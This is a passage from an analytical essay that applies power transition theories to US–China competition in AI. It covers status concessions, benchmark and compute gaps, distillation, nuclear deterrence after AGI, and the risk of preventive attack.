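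Japan's acceptance did not last. In 1924 the US Congress banned Japanese immigration. Officers who had always opposed the 1922 ratio gained influence in the navy, and in 1934, after failing to win parity, Japan announced that it would leave the treaty system. This resembles the process Ward describes, in which each refusal makes moderates harder to defend.

But by 1934 world trade had also collapsed, other countries had raised tariffs against Japanese goods, and the Japanese army had seized Manchuria in 1931, largely for its resources and its position against the Soviet Union. Copeland's argument about expectations of trade explains those events at least as well. The refusals of 1919 and 1924 gave Japanese hardliners good arguments, but it is hard to show that the refusals did more. A racial equality clause seems unlikely to have kept the army out of Manchuria.

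### Scarce, cheap or costly

Only one state can be first, so if rank is all that matters, the leader loses as much as its rival gains, and status is no easier to share than territory. In *The Status of Status in World Politics*, MacDonald and Parent complain that scholars use "status" to mean both standing, which is a place in a ranking, and membership of a group. Membership is easier to share because a leader can admit another state to a group without leaving it, though each admission makes membership a little less special.

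A leader can also give up first place in one region or field and keep it in another. Britain let the United States lead in the Americas and still had the world's largest navy. This option is less useful when the rival wants first place in the region or field the leader values most. Murray thinks the United States would find such a concession especially hard because it has long seen itself as the one indispensable nation.

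If the leader sacrifices nothing in making a grant, the rising state also learns nothing about the leader's intentions. A grant is more believable if the leader visibly gives something up, as Salisbury did when he reversed himself within weeks. But others may then see the concession as weakness. Salisbury acted under threat, which by Gilpin's reasoning is the worst time to concede. The damage was limited because Britain was conceding to a country that had no plans to attack its main interests.

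A grant of status may also be too small to prevent a challenge. Suppose a rising state would gain 10 units by challenging the order, 4 of them prestige, and lose 8 in the attempt. If the leader recognizes the state's rank in advance, a challenge would gain it only 6 units, so it keeps the peace. If prestige were worth only 1 of the 10 units, a challenge would still gain it 9 after recognition, so it would challenge anyway. Even in the first case, the peace may be temporary. Once the rising state has grown enough to reduce its losses to 5, the remaining 6 units are worth fighting for. Recognition delays a challenge, and how long depends on motives that the leader can't observe.

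### China's claims in AI governance

China has asked for both status and capabilities at once. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and calls for developing countries to have a larger voice. It also objects to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, a complaint about American export controls. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

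American policy in 2023 and 2024 came close to testing whether recognition can replace access. China took part in the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, and signed its declaration alongside the United States. In 2024, the two countries co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. That November, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Over the same period, the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, most notably in October 2023 and December 2024. A day after the December controls, China banned exports to the United States of several metals used to make chips. The joint statements had not made the loss of access acceptable to China, but they were few and modest, and China may have expected more.

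The Trump administration at first moved in nearly the opposite direction. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and that September an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralized global governance of AI. But in December President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. This combination looks more like Paris in 1919 than Venezuela, because China gained something material but no equal standing in rule-making. Trump did call his October 2025 meeting with Xi a "G2," which flattered China but gave it no formal say in decisions.

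The way the United States offers chips can affect how much China wants them. In July 2025, after Washington agreed to resume sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the commerce secretary said on television that China was not getting America's best, second-best or third-best products. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chinese officials also said they feared hidden security flaws, and they wanted to help China's own chipmakers. As in the historical cases, wounded pride and material interest pushed toward the same decision.

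Recognition is a poor substitute for chips and models, partly because a country may need advanced models to have status in AI, as it needed battleships to be seen as a great power in 1900. If so, a seat on a committee wouldn't make other countries see China as a leading AI power. China's demand for equality also includes the right to develop AI without foreign obstruction, so an American government that accepted the principle of equality but kept the controls would seem to be breaking its word.

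China can also gain recognition from countries other than the United States. Murray observes that China presents itself sometimes as a great power and sometimes as the spokesman for countries that the great powers ignore. A Shanghai organization could bring it respect from those countries even if Washington stayed away. An American refusal might then do less harm than Ward's theory suggests, because China would have another way to gain status.

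Joining such a body, or giving China a larger role in an existing one, need not require the United States to give up much. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adjustments within an institution from a change in what it does. It would not count a shift in voting shares at the International Monetary Fund as a new order, but it would if China took over the Fund's leadership and began lending without conditions. By that standard, equal seats for China in talks on AI testing or accidents would be a small concession, while a Chinese-led body whose rules limited American companies or forbade export controls would be a large one.

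## Does a lead in frontier AI count as power?

American and Chinese leaders both treat advanced AI as a source of national strength. Whether Organski, Gilpin and Copeland would agree depends on what each means by power, and the answer affects what the leading country risks by sharing its models. Giving a rival access transfers power directly if the best models make a country powerful as soon as its companies build them. If models only help a country become powerful later, the effect of sharing depends on what each country does with them.

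### What each theory would count

Organski's followers measure power as a country's total output multiplied by its government's political capacity, as Kugler and Tammen explain in *Regional Challenge*. This formula has no separate term for technology, so a new AI model adds to a country's power only when it raises output or helps the government tax and organize. If AI raised both output and political capacity by 10 percent, the country's power would grow by 21 percent.

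Kugler and Tammen thought population ultimately limits how powerful a country can be. They concluded that the United States could not remain dominant in the long run, because China and India each had about four times as many people. AI that can do people's work would weaken this argument. Suppose a leader has 100 workers who produce 1 unit each, and a rival has 400 who produce 0.3 each, so the rival leads by 120 units to 100. If the leader runs AI systems that do the work of 50 more people at its own level of productivity, its output rises to 150 and it moves ahead. The rival can do the same, but the ranking then depends on chips and electricity as well as population.

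*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association in August, argues that Organski's theory is well suited to studying AI for this reason. Other scholars tend to treat AI as a single capability or a matter for one sector, while the preprint treats it as a general-purpose technology that changes the demographic, economic and political sources of power themselves. This is a good guide to where to look for AI's effects, but the argument is conceptual and leaves open which country gains more. AI could help an aging China replace missing workers, and it could also help the United States make up for its smaller population.

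In *The Global Transition*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) model the world economy using the United Nations' 2024 population forecasts. They project that in 2100 China will produce 14.9 percent of world output and the United States 14.4 percent. If AI makes capital's share of income grow ten times as fast as it has recently, the American share rises to 25.3 percent and the Chinese share to 16.9 percent. Population still matters. Without the faster AI, ending all immigration would cut the American share to 9.2 percent, a loss about half as large as the gain from AI. The result also depends on the model's calibration, which gives the United States a technological edge over China for the whole century.

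A lead in frontier AI fits most easily into Gilpin's definition of power, which includes technological capability. But he also expected technology to spread, and he tied prestige mainly to victory in war. A country's models could top every benchmark without changing other governments' views of who would win a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, like the internal combustion engine, which changed warfare by improving other equipment.

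Copeland would probably count a lead in AI models as potential power. But his examples of potential power (population, territory and raw materials) last much longer than a model, which loses much of its value once a rival builds a better one. The chips, power stations and engineers that produce the next model are closer to what he meant. A leader well ahead in those has little reason to see its decline as deep and inevitable, even if a rival briefly has the best model.

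| | What counts as power | Where a model lead enters | When it adds to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski and his successors | Population, productivity, political capacity | As a way to raise all three | When output or the government's reach grows |
| Gilpin | Economic, military and technological capability | As technological capability | At once, but it may soon spread |
| Copeland | Military, economic and potential power | As potential power, if the means to build more models come with it | When the state turns it into output or weapons |

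### Does inventing AI matter more than using it?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The country that built it would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it would not always succeed.

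CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects at home. Some of these could weaken the country that gets AGI first. If its government loses control of the AI or faces unrest because of it, the country might be worse off than if its rival had gotten AGI first.

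The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that scholars of power transitions have paid too much attention to which country invents new technologies and dominates new industries. In his view, it matters more how quickly a country spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through its whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, which Gilpin saw as one of the industries behind its rise. But the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economy.

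A country with worse models could gain more from AI if more of its economy used them. Suppose the leader's models raise productivity by 40 percent wherever firms use them, but only a fifth of its economy does. The leader's output rises by 8 percent. If the rival's older models raise productivity by 30 percent and half its economy uses them, its output rises by 15 percent. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks Chinese leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use.

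AI may spread faster than the technologies in Ding's cases. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to replace their machinery and rearrange their floors, whereas AI is software and may eventually help install itself. People would still have to agree on how to use it. James Fearon, whose 1995 article explained why states fail to reach bargains that would avoid war, argues in Kreps and colleagues that even if an AGI designed a brilliant drone swarm, someone would have to build the factories and reorganize the armed forces. Each step would involve thousands of decisions over which people have conflicting interests.

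### When could a short lead last?

Unlike earlier general-purpose technologies, AI can help develop its own successors. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its models become good enough to speed up AI research tenfold. Before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in five years. The rival may then speed up too and stay only six months behind, but the gap in capability between the two countries' models is now much larger.

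Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* extends this reasoning to whole economies, suggesting that the country leading in AI might gain a decisive advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. If two economies are on the same growth path, one a year behind the other, and output doubles every twenty years, the leading economy is about 3.5 percent larger. If AI shortened the doubling time to one year, the same delay would make the leading economy twice as large as the other. Forethought sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop this.

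Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies to study when an early lead in AGI fades and when it compounds. The model tracks the gaps between the economies in technology, deployment and computer hardware. In the model, better technology leads to wider use. Companies learn from that use and improve the technology further, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and delays in building up capital counteract this cycle. In simulations covering a wide range of assumptions, some leads disappear while others grow into extreme dominance.

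In a simplified version of the model, feedback widens the gap by a share *a* each year and imitation narrows it by a share *c*. After *n* years, a gap of *G* becomes *G*(1 + *a* − *c*)^*n*. Suppose the gap starts at 10 percent and *c* is 15 percent. If *a* is 5 percent, the gap falls to about 3.5 percent in ten years. If *a* is 25 percent, it grows to about 26 percent.

A government would find it hard to tell early on which of these futures it faced. If *a* is 14 percent, the gap is 9 percent after ten years, and if *a* is 16 percent, it is 11 percent. The first gap will eventually close and the second will keep growing, but a government with a decade of data could barely tell them apart. Sytsma also finds that a follower gains most by acting while the gap is still small, so the follower may have to act before it has good evidence that the lead will last.

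Sytsma and Ding partly agree. Sytsma finds that AI-driven research, learning from widespread use, and reinvesting the profits from that use could each produce lasting dominance. The last two depend on deployment, the factor Ding emphasizes, so a country with the best models but slow adoption would benefit much less from them. Only AI-driven research could let a country pull far ahead in technology while most of its economy carried on as before. According to Sytsma, it is also the hardest route for a follower to interrupt once it is under way.

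Sytsma's results depend on the assumptions that AGI can fully replace human labor, that companies can deploy it reliably, and that nobody loses control of it. Vaynman and Volpe expect no substantial delay between the major powers' breakthroughs, so they doubt that either country will have time to reshape the international order. They point to China's rapid progress despite export controls. That is reasonable evidence about the past few years, but people still did most AI research then. A lasting lead is possible, and nothing in the earlier history of technology rules it out, but being first is not enough to secure one.

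### Would an AI lead let one nuclear power defeat another?

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that overwhelms an enemy's defenses. AGI might also shift the wider military balance, for example between forces that hide and forces that try to find them. Fearon argues that neither possibility is likely enough to justify an intense arms race or a preemptive attack. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence, so that his argument does not depend on how advanced the technology becomes.

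Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a great power to protect it. If American wealth and thousands of extra warheads do not make North Korea safe to invade, an economy made even larger by AGI would not either.

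To change this, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. For a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 targets and an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy them all only 13 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent per target, at least one would survive about 18 percent of the time. Fearon adds that the attacker could not trust such figures, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

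The defender can also respond by adding decoys, moving its weapons at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even if AI made it impossible for missile submarines to hide in the oceans, countries could put them in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

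Fearon thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. Attackers can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or send more missiles. If missile defense became nearly perfect, they could smuggle small bombs into the country or release them from underwater drones near its ports. Fearon concedes that an AGI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat these measures, but points out that nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor concern.

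Nuclear states can still fight each other. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to each side, and a disputed island is worth 20 units to one and 5 to the other, the first will accept up to a 20 percent risk of nuclear war and the second only 5 percent. Doubling the second country's economy would not change its maximum bid unless it also changed the value that country places on the island or the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war.

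In the earlier illustration of preventive war, no shift in power justified fighting if the war would be destructive enough. Fearon in effect argues that war between nuclear powers will still be that destructive after AGI. If he is right, Gilpin's hegemonic war remains irrational for both sides, however large the AI lead becomes.

Fearon expects AGI to matter in conventional war. A country that was first to improve its targeting might seize territory that the rival valued less than its own survival. China might use such targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would usually favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. He also warns that countries that fear for their nuclear deterrents will build more weapons and adopt riskier ways of controlling them. But he worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make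 biological weapons, and about propaganda that leaves societies less able to act together. In Organski's terms, such propaganda would lower a country's political capacity while AI raised its output.

Fearon makes a strong case that an AI lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but the case that it would bring little power of other kinds is less convincing. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it lost its allies in eastern Europe and then broke apart, partly because its economy had fallen so far behind. A country that grew much faster than its rivals could offer better trade terms, pay for more allies and write more of the rules. Its rivals would be safe from invasion but might still lose most of their influence over the international order, and Organski and Gilpin thought great powers were competing for that influence.

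### What leaders believe about AGI

Governments act on what they expect AI to do, and they may expect too much. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than when it arrives or what it can do. He defines AGI as AI that does a broad range of complex tasks better or more efficiently than people and can improve itself. Advocates of AGI claim it would bring four capabilities, and Fearon's chapter casts doubt on the boldest version of each.

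| Capability that advocates expect | What Fearon's argument implies |
|---|---|
| Military and cyber attacks that other states cannot resist | Useful in some conventional wars, but unable to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state |
| Defenses that make a country invulnerable, even to nuclear attack | Very unlikely, since attackers have many other ways to deliver a bomb |
| Explosive growth that shifts the distribution of power | Possible, but not a way to conquer a nuclear state |
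| Information tools that can reprogram a rival's political system | Fanciful in this form; more distrust and division are likelier |

A leader who believed in the first two capabilities might think that losing the race threatened the country's survival. Mueller thinks this could tempt a government to attack a rival's AI program, even if the threat was imaginary. The fear is harder to correct because governments don't control the public discussion, and companies that need investors have good reasons to make AGI sound as powerful as possible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller blame the dangers of an all-out race on the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

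Mueller does not expect these beliefs to lead easily to a major war. Leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large, and deterrence has often worked between states that hated each other. But Copeland's theory depends on expected decline, so a false belief about AGI could have much the same effect as a real loss of power. Officials who wrongly assume that a lead in models guarantees military superiority may also become complacent and neglect the factories and forces that would turn the models into weapons.

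### Who controls the lead?

The American lead in AI belongs mostly to private firms, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whereas the United States did not need a company's permission to use its first atomic bombs. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Private companies also understand the models better than the officials who would regulate them do.

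Whether a government can control its AI companies matters most for Organski's theory, in which power depends partly on the government's political capacity. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. At the same time, American forces were using Anthropic's model, Claude, in operations in Iran. The government could punish the company and already had access to much of what it made, but it could not simply dictate the terms.

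Segal thinks China has an advantage here because the Communist Party is clearly in command of its technology firms, even when their interests differ. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that an American company had built. But control can slow invention, and Segal warns that American officials could slow it by overreaching. Private ownership may matter less in an emergency. During the Second World War, the American government got privately owned car companies to build tanks and bombers.

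A company's lead is also easy to lose. A trained AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying to develop it. After its spies stole atomic secrets, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plutonium plants, whereas someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it and people who know how. Mueller expects that China would make espionage a priority if it were close behind. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

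Companies can also sell what gives their country its lead. When a company sells access to a model over the internet, foreign customers get much of the economic benefit, but the company can still cut them off. Segal notes that technology firms could use this power against weaker states in disputes over taxes or regulation. By Copeland's reasoning, customers who feared being cut off would have good reason to look for another supplier. If the company releases the model file itself, it permanently loses the ability to cut users off.

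Someone who steals today's model doesn't get the chips to run millions of copies or the research team that will build the next one. The United States could therefore keep much of its lead after a theft if it still had far more chips and better researchers. It could also lose much of that lead if its chips and researchers moved abroad, even if no model were stolen.

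## Is the United States a declining leader in AI?

American companies still build the most capable AI models in late 2026, but for power transition theory, whether that lead is shrinking or growing matters more. If China is closing the gap, the United States is the declining state and has the preventive motive. If the United States is pulling away, China is the declining state, even though it never led, and has a reason to act before the gap becomes too wide to close.

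Copeland's theory covers the second case because it allows a declining state to attack from second place when there are only two great powers, while Organski would see no danger in that case.

| Trend in AI | Organski | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| China closes the gap | Danger grows, mainly from a dissatisfied China | The United States has the preventive motive |
| The United States pulls away | Danger recedes | China has the preventive motive |

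### How far behind are Chinese models?

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmark tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to fourteen months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous record, 169, also belonged to an American model.

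Many observers thought China had caught up in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot announced a model called Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. By late November opinion had shifted, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to as much as nine months.

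Gaps measured in percentages look much smaller. Stanford's annual AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at about 3 percent.

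Estimates of the American lead over China in AI can depend on which benchmarks are used. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched American models that were about two months old. On its own set of benchmarks, which included unpublished tests, CAISI (2026) found V4 about eight months behind. V4 scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but it scored only 44 percent on an unpublished programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

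CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the odds of success depend on the difference between them. Its estimates imply that GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving any task. On an easy task that V4 solves 97 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8 percent of the time, a gap of less than 3 points. On a harder task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 points. The gap in success rates therefore shrinks as both models near a perfect score, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

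Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these lags are a fair but indirect guide to the gap between the United States and China.

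The result also depends on which skill is tested. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, according to a count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). British and American government testers also gave Kimi K3 41 real software flaws to exploit. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41.

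Even a lag measured in months can mislead. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch index. At the long-run pace Epoch AI measured, 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the frontier must have been rising much faster, at roughly 24 points a year. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was about 9 points behind the best American one. A government that measured the gap in months would have thought China was catching up in early 2026, even though the gap in points had barely changed.

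### Who will have the computing power?

Test scores describe existing models, while computing power affects how many experiments a country's companies can run, how large their next models can be and how many customers they can serve. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch's figures, reports that the American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18 percent, but many of its chips are less powerful.

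China's own industry is unlikely to close this gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese factories can't yet make this memory in large quantities. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

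Washington could change this trend by selling more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Any forecast of an American advantage in computing power therefore depends partly on American policy.

Chinese companies have stayed closer to American ones in models than in chips, partly because they use their chips efficiently. They also rent computing power abroad, so figures on chips arriving in China understate the computing power available to them. Chips also take time to affect models, since a data center that opens today may not produce a better model for a year.

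### Adoption at home and abroad

Figures on adoption are older and harder to compare. A Chinese government agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 36 percent of the population. Earlier that year, the Pew Research Center found that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The Chinese figure covers all generative AI products, not just ChatGPT, and neither figure measures how much AI adds to output. The Chinese government aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents in key sectors by 2027. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report also puts China ahead in robots, which may matter more for factories than chatbots do.

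American companies have begun to adopt Chinese models too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, so their popularity doesn't show that China has the most capable models. Using them also helps the American economy. China gains some influence over which tools developers learn and which standards they follow, but it can't switch off a model that a company has already downloaded.

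China also has more companies that could produce the next strong model. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with dozens of capable Chinese ones. Comparing only the best model from each country misses this difference.

### Three forecasts

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that American policy will decide the trend. It describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying its models and speeds up adoption among democracies. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap systems abroad, so the balance of power moves in its favor even though its models are slightly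 worse.

Anthropic thinks the wide lead would deter aggression and a close race would be destabilizing, which is roughly Organski's view. By Copeland's reasoning, the wide lead is also dangerous because it gives China the preventive motive. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since Chinese companies compete with it. Its evidence on chips is strong, but its claim that computing power decides who leads is hard to test, because whenever a Chinese model does well, Anthropic can credit smuggled chips, foreign data centers or copying.

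Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute expects neither the United States nor China to pull far ahead. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he describes China as an aggressive fast follower whose labs trail American labs by months at a fraction of the cost. Epoch's record since 2023 fits this description, because Chinese models have neither reached the frontier nor dropped far behind it for long. If the pattern continues and AI does not greatly speed up its own development, neither state is clearly declining in AI.

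Other observers credit much of China's progress to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than discovering the same methods independently. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

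Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although American companies' terms of service restrict it. Its importance is disputed. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an American official who said Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

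Kimi K3's uneven results are some evidence for distillation, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with hacking, so a company copying their models would collect few good answers on that subject. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, or more into the benchmarks it planned to publish. A better test would be whether the lag grows once American companies make copying harder. Ahmed lists both export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the lag may grow, so it is difficult to separate their effects.

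If China is catching up mostly through distillation, it is like the imitator in the earlier model of Gilpin's argument and will fall back if American companies slow the copying. The recent narrowing of the gap would then be a poor guide to the next few years.

### The wider balance of power

AI is only one part of national power, and the evidence of American decline in the other parts is mixed. At market exchange rates, China's economy grew to about three-quarters the size of the American economy in 2021, close to the 80 percent that Organski's followers treat as parity. By 2024 the ratio had fallen to about 65 percent, mainly because the dollar was strong and prices rose faster in the United States. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy passed the American economy in the mid-2010s and was about 30 percent larger in 2024. It was also growing faster, at about 5 percent a year compared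 with 2.8 percent for the United States.

The United States has a large but slowly shrinking military lead over China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China spent $314 billion on its military in 2024, less than a third of the American total of $997 billion. But China's spending rose slightly faster than American spending that year, and China can concentrate its forces in Asia. The institute also estimates that China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 350 in early 2022 to 600 in early 2025, while the United States had about 3,700.

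Measured by price-adjusted output and population, the United States looks a little like Germany in 1914 as Copeland describes it, ahead in military power but behind in economic and potential power. The American advantage in chips and data centers weakens the comparison because it gives American leaders a reason to expect that they can recover.

### Which state is declining?

| Indicator | Recent trend | Declining state |
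|---|---|---|
| Percentage gap on tests | Narrowed during 2026 | United States |
| Lag in months | Narrowed by July 2026, may now be widening | United States until July, perhaps China since |
| Points on the Epoch index | Little change from late 2025 to May 2026 | Neither |
| Share of new computing power | American share rising | China |
| Adoption in the economy | No comparable trend | Unclear |
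| American companies' use of Chinese models | Growing | United States, but only in market influence |
| Output at market exchange rates | China fell back from 2021 to 2024 | China |
| Output adjusted for prices | China ahead and growing faster | United States |
| Military spending and warheads | China growing faster from a lower level | United States |

Copeland's theory focuses on what a state expects to happen. For AI alone, computing power therefore deserves the most weight, because chips limit what a state can build next. China is the declining state by that indicator, at least while the export controls hold. But officials in Washington may pay more attention to each new Chinese model, while officials in Beijing worry about the supply of chips. Each government could then conclude that its own country is losing ground.

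## Would a state attack to keep or break an AI lead?

If officials in Washington and Beijing both think they are losing ground, each government may consider stopping the other's AI program by force. RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess this risk in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and conclude that a war over it is unlikely. If one does break out, they think it is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to stop a rival from getting a monopoly.

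### What would make a government attack

In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable.

Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to fight. Their idea of inevitable conflict includes both armed attack and excessive demands by a stronger rival, which the declining leader also fears in Fearon's account of the commitment problem.

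A state gains by attacking a rival only if *q* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *L* is what the state would lose if the rival used AGI against it, *q* is the chance that the rival would do so, *e* is the share of that loss that an attack would prevent, and *C* is what the state would lose by attacking. A low enough value of *q*, *e* or *L* can prevent an attack, even if the other two are high.

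A government therefore has to hold several beliefs at once before an attack looks worthwhile, which is partly why the risk of war could be low even if AGI proves very powerful. Burdette and Demelash write that leaders might risk an attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war.

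### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios for preventive military action. The working paper compares the chances of preventive war, while the version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares the chances of preventive attacks. A government might sabotage a rival's program without starting a war, so a low risk of war doesn't imply an equally low risk of sabotage.

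A state with a monopoly can be more likely to attack than a state about to fall behind, even though the state about to fall behind has more to lose. The invented figures below show how this can happen, assuming that either side would lose 300 in a general war.

| | State that is behind attacks to prevent a monopoly | State with AGI attacks to keep its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the rival uses AGI against it | 100 | 60 |
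| Chance that the rival would do so | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the loss that an attack would prevent | 40% | 80% |
| Expected benefit of attacking | 20 | 24 |
| Chance of general war | 10% | 5% |
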